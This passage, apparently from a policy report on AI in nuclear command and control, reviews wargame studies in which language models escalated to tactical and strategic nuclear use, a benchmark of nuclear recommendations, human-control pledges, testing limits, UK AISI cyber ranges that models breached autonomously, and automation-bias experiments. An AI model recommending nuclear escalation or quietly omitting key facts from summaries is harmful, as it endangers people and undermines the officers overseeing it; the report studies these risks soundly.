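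Both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars in the bottom row came from simulated accidents. In one, the model had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned this into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. One case in 42 is too few to estimate a rate. Even if the 42 seats were independent, it would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 per cent to more than 12 per cent. The accidents show that a model can avoid choosing the highest level and still leave very little room for a mistake.

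The figures for tactical weapons are harder to dismiss, because all three models used them in most of their games. Nuclear pressure usually did not make the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of tactical uses. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and when the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence.

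Deadlines were associated with the largest change in behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches against other models. Its opponents kept predicting restraint because it had shown restraint earlier in the same game. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

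The set-up encouraged escalation in other ways. Payne described the leader of one of the two countries to the models as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Some scenarios included a warning that the country could lose its allies if it backed down. Every game had a winner, and because no real cities were destroyed, the models had little reason beyond their training and instructions to treat nuclear use as a disaster. No group of people played the same games for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

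### 151 scenarios, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, took a different approach in August 2026. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping another country from acquiring them. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to the text. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

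The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, each had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM. Restraint in one area did not predict restraint in another. Claude's answers were among the least forceful in crisis scenarios, but they rejected cooperation on arms control more often than those of five of the other seven models. In the scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, nearly every answer from every model opposed acquiring them.

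The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of these prompts, the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. But in the escalation scenarios the models showed only small preferences for options in particular positions, which suggests that order was not the main cause.

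The 43 per cent figure is far from what random answers would produce. If a model gave its most common answer to each prompt 85 per cent of the time, all five answers would agree on only $0.85^5$, or about 44 per cent, of prompts. But a staff may ask only once. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a given situation, one test will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and five tests will all miss it 59 per cent of the time.

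Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases. DeepSeek was the least consistent. In 78 per cent of the cases where it recommended nuclear use, it also gave at least one non-nuclear answer to the same prompt.

The choice of country mattered more than the added sentences. With North Korea as the decision-maker, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues rightly decline to call this bias. Some countries' doctrines do threaten early nuclear use, and a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model would predict a nuclear option much more often for an American analyst asking about North Korea than for a North Korean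 analyst asking about the United States, and nobody knows whether the difference is the right size.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers added a sentence about a threat to the country's survival and another that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Mentioning a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Other researchers have found larger effects from changes that should not matter. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, and Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions.

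GPT-5.2 was tested in both of the 2026 studies, with very different results. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended their use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the benchmark. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is per game and the second is per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 per cent of games. The rest probably comes from the design of the studies. Unlike a single multiple-choice question, a game has earlier moves that accumulate, an opponent that also escalates, and sometimes a deadline that makes a defeat final.

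Neither result is therefore the model's "true" rate of nuclear escalation. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options leave out common responses such as asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a small sample of the escalation prompts, the models selected it 19 per cent of the time.

### Playing a leader and assisting a staff

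Payne does not expect governments to use models as leaders. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which builds on the King's College research, similarly argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

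When a model plays a leader, the simulation carries out its choices, whereas a model that assists a staff writes text that an officer may correct, ignore or never read. This should make a rash recommendation much less dangerous, because a proposal to use nuclear weapons is about the most noticeable thing a model could write. Officers rejected false missile counts in 1979 and 1980, and they could presumably also reject a rash recommendation from a model.

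They would have more difficulty noticing an omission. Suppose a model summarises a file that contains ten facts a president ought to know, and includes each one 98 per cent of the time. If the omissions are independent, about 18 per cent of summaries will leave out at least one fact ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). A reader of the summary has no reason to suspect this, and an officer who reads the whole file to check loses most of the time the model saved. A model that never escalated in Payne's games could still make this kind of error.

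The order and number of options can also matter. If a model lists a nuclear threat as one of three courses of action, staff may come to see it as an ordinary choice, even if they reject it at the time. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help normalise such threats. This effect is plausible but untested, since their experiment involved no human decision-makers.

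Few studies directly compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. A staff can learn something from this result about the advice it might receive, but not about what people would do with that advice.

A more informative experiment would give two groups of officers the same information, let only one group use a model, and compare their decisions. Researchers would also need to test the finished system, because its instructions, documents and connected software can all change its behaviour, and because developers have already released successors to the models in both studies.

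### Promises of human control

Governments have responded mainly with promises about people. The wording of the three best-known commitments differs in ways that matter for decision support.

| Commitment | What must remain human | Software that informs the decision |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | Control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Included if its work is "critical" |
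| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Positive human action in carrying out a president's decision | Not mentioned directly |

The three Western governments made their promise in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is the broadest of the three promises because it includes the word "informing". About 60 countries endorsed similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

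Two months later, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower statement at a meeting in Peru. It was still an advance, since China had not previously joined the United States in such a commitment. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for one, call it a valuable first step and say much work remains. The statement's wording would still allow a language model to write every warning summary and strike option, as long as a person made the final choice.

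Section 1638 declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how weapons function, how forces validate orders, and the need for human action to carry out a president's decision. These provisions protect the steps that follow the president's decision. Because the section is a statement of policy, it sets no technical standard for contractors to meet.

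Cotton used the same wording before the Senate in March 2025, which suggests that the broader American policy outlasted the change of president. Wider agreement has been harder to reach. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia both voted against it.

Even the 2022 wording leaves the important terms undefined. Suppose a model reads 200 reports and produces one page, an analyst approves the page, and the president bases a decision on it. If the model left out the notice of a missile test and the analyst had no time to look for it, nobody controlled the step that went wrong, even though a person was involved at every stage. The governments have not said whether selecting those reports is an action "critical to informing" a decision. Nor have they said whether the analyst must have access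 to the originals, how much time a meaningful check requires, or whether supervising the software without approving each output would be enough.

Other countries could not easily check compliance with a more precise promise either. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could not use an instrument to determine whether an officer had read the reports or only the model's summary of them.

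## How fast-improving algorithms make military risk harder to assess

An assessment of military software can go out of date much sooner than an inspection of a missile, depending partly on how fast that kind of algorithm improves. An inspector who measured a missile's neutrons could expect the missile to be much the same a year later.

### Different rates of improvement

Algorithms improve at very different rates. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 "families" of algorithms, each of which solves a particular problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if the number of steps it needed grew more slowly with the size of the problem. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement. The median family improved by 15 per cent a year on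 problems with a million items. But 14 per cent of the families improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, because a new method made practical a calculation that had been far too slow.

Algorithms also improved in jumps, whereas hardware improved fairly smoothly. In 1971 Donald Knuth greatly reduced the time needed to build an optimal search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, and two other researchers reduced it much further that same year. Their method was still the fastest exact one fifty years later. A forecaster extrapolating from recent progress would have predicted too little improvement before 1971 and too much afterward.

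All the algorithms in this survey are exact, meaning they guarantee the right answer. A better algorithm gives the same answer faster, so an engineer who has checked the old program's results has little reason to doubt the new one's, apart from ordinary bugs. But a learned model usually improves by giving different answers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the progress of language models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached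 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress clearly sped up on several measures around 2024, starting with models trained to reason step by step. But it warns that progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Judging whether a launch is part of an attack is one such task.

Progress can be uneven even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

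A rule-based system improves only when somebody rewrites its rules. If a warning centre used fixed thresholds, a small classifier and a language model, they would therefore become outdated at different rates, and a single date for the next review would not suit all of them.

### What can change during a two-year review

Suppose that review and purchase together take 24 months. That is roughly how long Space Systems Command allowed for moving its false-track classifier from study to service. If a capability doubles every $d$ months, then over $L$ months it grows by a factor of

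$$G = 2^{L/d}$$

If time horizons double every seven months, a model with a one-hour horizon at the start of a two-year review would have successors with horizons of about 11 hours by the end. If they double every 3.6 months, the successors would have horizons of about 100 hours.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which in turn depends on the tasks in the test. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over two years, that revision raises the growth factor from about 100 to about 300.

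None of these factors measures the reliability of missile warning. A model's horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the time, and a warning system that missed half of all launches would be useless. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph with a success threshold of only 50 per cent doesn't address reliability at all.

The difference is large. In METR's 2025 results, horizons for 80 per cent success were about five times shorter than those for 50 per cent. METR fits a logistic curve to its data, and if that curve held all the way to 99.99 per cent success, the ratio between the two horizons would be

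$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{99.99}} = 5^{\,\ln 9999/\ln 4} \approx 44{,}000$$

A horizon of 27 hours would shrink to about two seconds. This is not a usable estimate, because the data cannot support a horizon for 99 per cent success, let alone 99.99, as one of METR's researchers explains in a note on the method's limits (METR 2026). But it does show that an assessor can learn little from a 50 per cent figure about a task that must almost never fail.

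The same note also puts horizons for visual work on a computer 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with records of real work inside AI companies. At OpenAI, he finds 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for unclear requests and broken tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Assessors are therefore unsure how capable these systems are now, as well as how fast they are improving.

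What the growth factors do measure is how much the software on the market could change while a review is under way.

### When the reviewed model is not the one in use

At the end of a two-year review, the buyer can install the version that the reviewers tested or a newer one. The tested version may by then be far behind what other countries have, but the review does not cover the newer one.

It is tempting to treat the old review as a minimum, on the assumption that the new version will do at least as well. That assumption is often right on average and can still be wrong on particular cases. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports a test in which language models answered questions about four decades of satellite images. Each model tried 226 of the questions three times:

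| Result over three attempts | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 190 | 184 |
| Right once or twice | 20 | 11 |
| Wrong every time | 16 | 31 |

The later version did slightly worse overall, but the difference was six questions and could easily be chance. The number of questions it always got wrong nearly doubled, which is harder to dismiss. Its answers were also more consistent, so a tester who treated consistency as a sign of quality would have preferred it.

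These two models may not be typical, since most new versions of language models score better than the old ones. But one such case shows that a newer version can't be assumed to be better without testing it. An engineer who updates an expert system can list the rules that changed and concentrate on the cases they affect, but retraining a neural network produces no comparable list.

### Rare failures and 30,000 tests

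A model's average performance can rise a lot while some simple failures remain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less there than on text.

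Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a series of answers is less likely to be entirely right than a single answer. But a warning system also has to be right many times in a row, so the lower figure is more relevant. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary use, since the researchers looked for questions on which a failure would be surprising. The failures are also becoming less common. Google's announcement of the exam, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026), describes significant progress over six months.

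A more accurate model can still lead to more failures in total if people use it more. Suppose a staff has a model write 100 summaries a week, and two of them contain a serious error. A new model reduces the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the staff trusts it with 1,000 summaries a week. Five summaries a week now contain a serious error, and an officer has to read about 200 to find one. Automation bias would make the officer less likely to keep looking.

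To show that failures are rare enough, testers need a very large number of trials. Suppose a system makes an error with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers must run enough trials that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

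$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

If the system makes one error during the test, the number rises to about 47,000.

For an error rate of 1 in 100, the formula gives about 300 trials. METR's note gives the same number for measuring a horizon at 99 per cent success, which would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. According to the note, the share of broken or wrongly labelled tasks would also have to be far below 1 per cent, because otherwise even a perfect model would appear to fail too often. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the answer key would have to be almost free of mistakes.

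Missile-warning satellites detect more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, so personnel could collect 30,000 trials for measuring false alarms in under five months. Even then, a system that misjudged 1 event in 10,000 would produce about eight false alarms a year. The events are also not fully independent, since a hundred clouds lit by the same low sun are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

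Testing how often a system misses a missile launch is much harder. The figures from Space Systems Command imply about five real launches a month, and at that rate it would take 500 years to collect 30,000. Engineers could simulate that many in a few days, but they would know the error rate only for simulated launches.

Testers may have to repeat all of these trials when a model changes. If the change is small, the old results are still some evidence about the new version, but testers have no general rule for how much. If a supplier updated its model every three months, testers would have to run 120,000 trials a year to repeat the full set for each update.

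Engineers can reduce the work by running both versions on recorded data, without knowing the right answers, and investigating only the cases where the two disagree. The new version's error rate cannot exceed the old version's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the versions agree on 30,000 representative events, the engineers have good evidence that the new version's error rate on such events is not much higher than the old one's, without labelling anything. But the recordings come almost entirely from days without an attack, so the two versions could agree on all of them and still respond differently to an attack.

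An independent check also helps. If radar catches 99 of every 100 false alerts from the satellites, the satellite software needs an error rate of only 1 in 100 to bring the combined rate down to 1 in 10,000. Testers could demonstrate the software's 1 in 100 rate with about 300 error-free trials, but they would also have to show that the two systems don't fail together.

Developers can also spoil a test by using it too often. If they repair the model after every failed trial and then repeat the same trials, the test gradually becomes part of the training data. A pass then shows that the model can handle those 30,000 cases, but is weaker evidence that it can handle the next one.

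### Estimating what a rival can do

A government has even less information about other countries' software, and its estimates can go out of date just as quickly. A recent example comes from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a model completed one of these ranges for the first time. That range was a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in.

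AISI then built a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It had stronger security and no planted route, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. To succeed, a model had to obtain a reusable credential for an administrator's account. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

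| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

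An assessor who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded, correctly, that it could not break into this network, but that conclusion would have been a poor guide to what the next model could do. The result also shows that an ability is much easier to demonstrate than a lack of failures. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but that rate is enough for an attacker who can try again. The defender of a warning system, however, may need 30,000 trials without a failure to show that it is reliable enough.

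The test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it or responding. A setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore don't establish that either model could get into a real company's network from outside, and aren't evidence that one could break into an NC3 network, parts of which have no connection to the internet.

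These results are good evidence that a cyber-risk assessment can expire within a year. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review any assessment they had made in 2025 or earlier. AISI thinks that models with similar abilities and openly downloadable weights may appear in 2027. If so, a country with no leading AI company could gain these abilities by downloading the weights.

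AISI had direct access to the models, which an intelligence agency studying a rival would not normally have. Even good access may not produce evidence that outsiders can check. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that development, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a weaker reason for secrecy than a military has.

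Older arms estimates were uncertain too, but missile silos take a long time to build and satellites can photograph them. Software can improve without any visible change to the launcher, radar or command post that uses it. If a rival's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, an estimate that was accurate when written would be too low by a factor of 10 a year later, or by a factor of about 3 if the doubling took seven months. Analysts would also have to guess how much a longer horizon would improve, say, the rival's ability to find mobile missiles.

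Arms control negotiations face the same difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas the state of the art in AI may change during negotiations. A treaty that limited a specific type of model could be obsolete before countries signed it.

### How assessments from 2018 to 2025 have aged

Five older studies of AI and nuclear weapons offer a rough test of whether fast improvement makes assessments go out of date. Geist and Lohn wrote the earliest for RAND, drawing on expert workshops and looking ahead to 2040. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green followed a year later with *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). The other three are by Hruby and Miller for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Chernavskikh for SIPRI, and Mishra and Reiner for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

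| Assessment | What it expected or described | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2018 | AI could weaken nuclear stability even with modest technical progress, by helping to track missiles or by advising leaders on escalation | Language models can give such advice in simulations, but there is no public evidence that a nuclear leader relies on one |
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2019 | Cautious bureaucracies would be slow to adopt machine learning in nuclear operations | Largely correct on the public evidence |
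| NTI, 2021 | Learned models in early warning would need transparency and validation methods that did not exist | A contractor says that new American warning software uses machine learning throughout, but the certification rules are classified |
| SIPRI, 2024 | Early-warning systems use rule-based AI, and people check the results | The description of the software is probably out of date for American satellites |
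| IST, 2025 | Machine learning could help with maintenance and network defence | Work on network security has advanced, but no public source names a product |

The expectations about organisations and people have held up best. Horowitz and colleagues expected governments to be cautious because deep networks were easy to deceive and sometimes learned things their designers had not intended. Both problems remain, and American commanders still promise to keep people involved. Horowitz and colleagues also share a concern about automation bias with Hruby and Miller, and it applies as much to a language model's summary as it did to a radar display.

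Descriptions of the technology have become outdated faster. In their 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues generally used "autonomous system" to mean software with hand-written rules, because that was what armed forces had. Language models arrived within five years. The paper gives a good account of how rules fail in unfamiliar situations, but it offers little on how a language model can write a fluent summary that leaves something out.

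RAND's paper did better on this point because it considered AI as an adviser without tying its argument to a particular method. A statement about a method, such as "early warning is rule-based", needs a date and a source because the method may change, whereas a statement about a role, such as "software that advises on escalation needs an independent check", can still hold after the algorithm changes.

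Old evidence, as well as fast improvement, can make an assessment out of date. The main evidence for SIPRI's case, the 2014 radar visit, was already ten years old when the paper appeared.

The record moderately supports the claim. None of the five has proved badly wrong, which counts against the idea that useful assessment is impossible. But they mostly described what could happen, without giving probabilities or near-term dates, and such statements are hard to prove wrong. Horowitz and colleagues also expected countries that feared losing their ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation. That is plausible and consistent with Perimeter, but Russia and China publish too little for anyone to tell whether it has held since 2019.

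### Does slow procurement protect nuclear command?

If nuclear command adopts new software slowly, fast progress elsewhere may not matter much. NORAD took 13 years to get its 427M computers from planning to acceptance, and hardware that old could not have run a large neural network. Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon's priorities suggests that nuclear operations are still slow to change.

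A government can also freeze a model by keeping a copy of the tested version on its own computers and refusing all updates. Because the weights then stay the same, the engineers need to run their 30,000 trials only once. The system will be old after a two-year review, but its certificate will still be valid, which may be a sensible choice for a nuclear command post.

This argument is persuasive for the steps that carry a launch order, because the order's fixed format leaves little for a learned model to add. Nobody needs to reassess those steps each time a company releases a new language model.

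The argument for freezing a model is less persuasive for early warning. A frozen model can become less accurate when the data it receives no longer resembles its training data. The Defense Innovation Unit also requested a constantly updated threat picture, and its users would presumably see a frozen version as a failure to deliver what they had ordered.

The argument also covers only the software inside nuclear command, but an officer in a warning centre might use a fully certified display alongside a report from a conventional system whose model changed last week.

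Freezing a country's own software does not slow its opponents. An old system may gain some protection from being isolated and unfamiliar, but the Astra models can build their own tools, which is a reason to rely less on unfamiliarity. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to fix known vulnerabilities within hours. If the operators of a nuclear command system followed this advice, they would have to install changes long before anyone could repeat months of testing, and Borning warned that fixes can introduce new errors. Waiting for the tests would leave a known weakness open, which is risky because attacks can be inexpensive; the median cost of a successful attack on Zero Energy was $168.

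## Whether newer algorithms raise or lower the risk of nuclear war

Nobody can calculate from experience how much a new algorithm changes the chance of nuclear war. The debate is therefore about narrower questions of cause and effect, such as whether better software produces fewer false alarms and whether officers then trust it too much. Researchers can test some of these separately, and they have learned the most about trust.

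### Fewer false alarms and more time

CNA lists four areas in which AI could reduce nuclear risk: keeping weapons safe and secure, helping nuclear forces survive an attack, giving leaders more time, and calming a crisis. Fewer false alarms would help with the last two. The best public evidence that software can reduce false alarms is still the false-track classifier, which cut false satellite tracks by 80 per cent in a study, but there are several steps between a track on a screen and a president's decision.

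Fewer alarms also reduce the risk only if people go on checking the ones that remain. If $N$ false alarms reach the officers each year, and they wrongly accept each one with probability $q$, the expected number they accept is

$$R = N \times q$$

Suppose new software cuts serious false alarms from four a year to one, but officers who rarely see an error trust it more, and $q$ rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. $R$ then rises from 0.004 to 0.005. There is some reason to expect $q$ to rise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

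An aid can also work as intended without improving its users' performance. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people looking for undersea threats used automatic cues sensibly, but the cues did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert. With cues, their detection held up when they were tired, which may matter more on a night shift in a warning centre.

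Machine learning models might detect a failing sensor early, for example by comparing each radar's readings with its neighbours' and reporting small differences that keep growing. However, a standard error check would have been enough to catch the failed chip of 1980. Newer algorithms could help more with inputs that nobody anticipated, such as the moon over Thule, by flagging data unlike anything in the archive. But a real attack would also be unlike anything in the archive, so the flag would give an officer a reason to be careful without helping them decide whether to treat the warning as an attack or a false alarm.

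Software that assesses an attack sooner leaves the president more time to decide before the missile lands. Critics, however, expect AI to reduce the time for decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a note from the Dutch research centre HCSS, makes a typical argument that AI speeds up operations, which leaves people less time to deliberate, and that drones or targeting software may misread routine actions as hostile.

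Both can be right, because they concern different periods. A missile's flight time depends on its speed and the distance it travels, and an opponent's AI cannot shorten it. The conventional fighting that might come before a nuclear decision has no such minimum length. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. A government whose radars and command posts came under attack at that pace would have little time to work out whether the attacker was also after its nuclear forces, and it could not count on the attacker choosing to go more slowly.

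### Experiments on automation bias

In a May 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from three features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent.

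These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that also adjusts for practice scores and attitudes to AI estimates the rate at 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so the cadets were still less than half as likely to follow it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This result is less reliable, because the analysis probably includes trials in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 524 AI trials. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

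The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). As people's familiarity with AI rose, their probability of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 19 per cent to a peak of 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. These figures measure reliance on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but they suggest that a little familiarity can be worse than none.

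People relied on bad advice far more in simulated drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 participants a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants tried to recall the symbol on one of them, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half the trials. When it did, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

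Some of this behaviour was reasonable, but it rested on a false assumption about the robot's accuracy. If two observers disagree about a question with two answers, it makes sense to side with the more accurate one. Participants who were right 72 per cent of the time should have switched if they thought the robot did better than that. The robot was no better than a coin toss, but participants never learned which answers were correct.

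The cadets could check the advice, whereas the people in the drone simulation could no longer see the symbol when Holbrook and colleagues asked them about the image. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments. An officer who has the original radar data is in a position more like the cadets', while one who has only a model's summary is closer to the people in the drone simulation.

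Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong automated advice, but not by enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to establish the AI's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A nuclear warning system that had been right for years would have had much longer to establish its credibility.

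Adding a second person does not reliably prevent automation bias either. In flight simulations cited in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Participants did better when researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

Advice can influence military judgement even when there is no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. The near-identical rates suggest that robots are no more persuasive than humans, although with groups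 this small the true rates could differ by about 26 percentage points. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice.

People can also trust software too little. In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), players discounted the output of AI decision aids and trusted human sources more. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. An officer who dismissed software's correct report that an alarm was false would make the same mistake.

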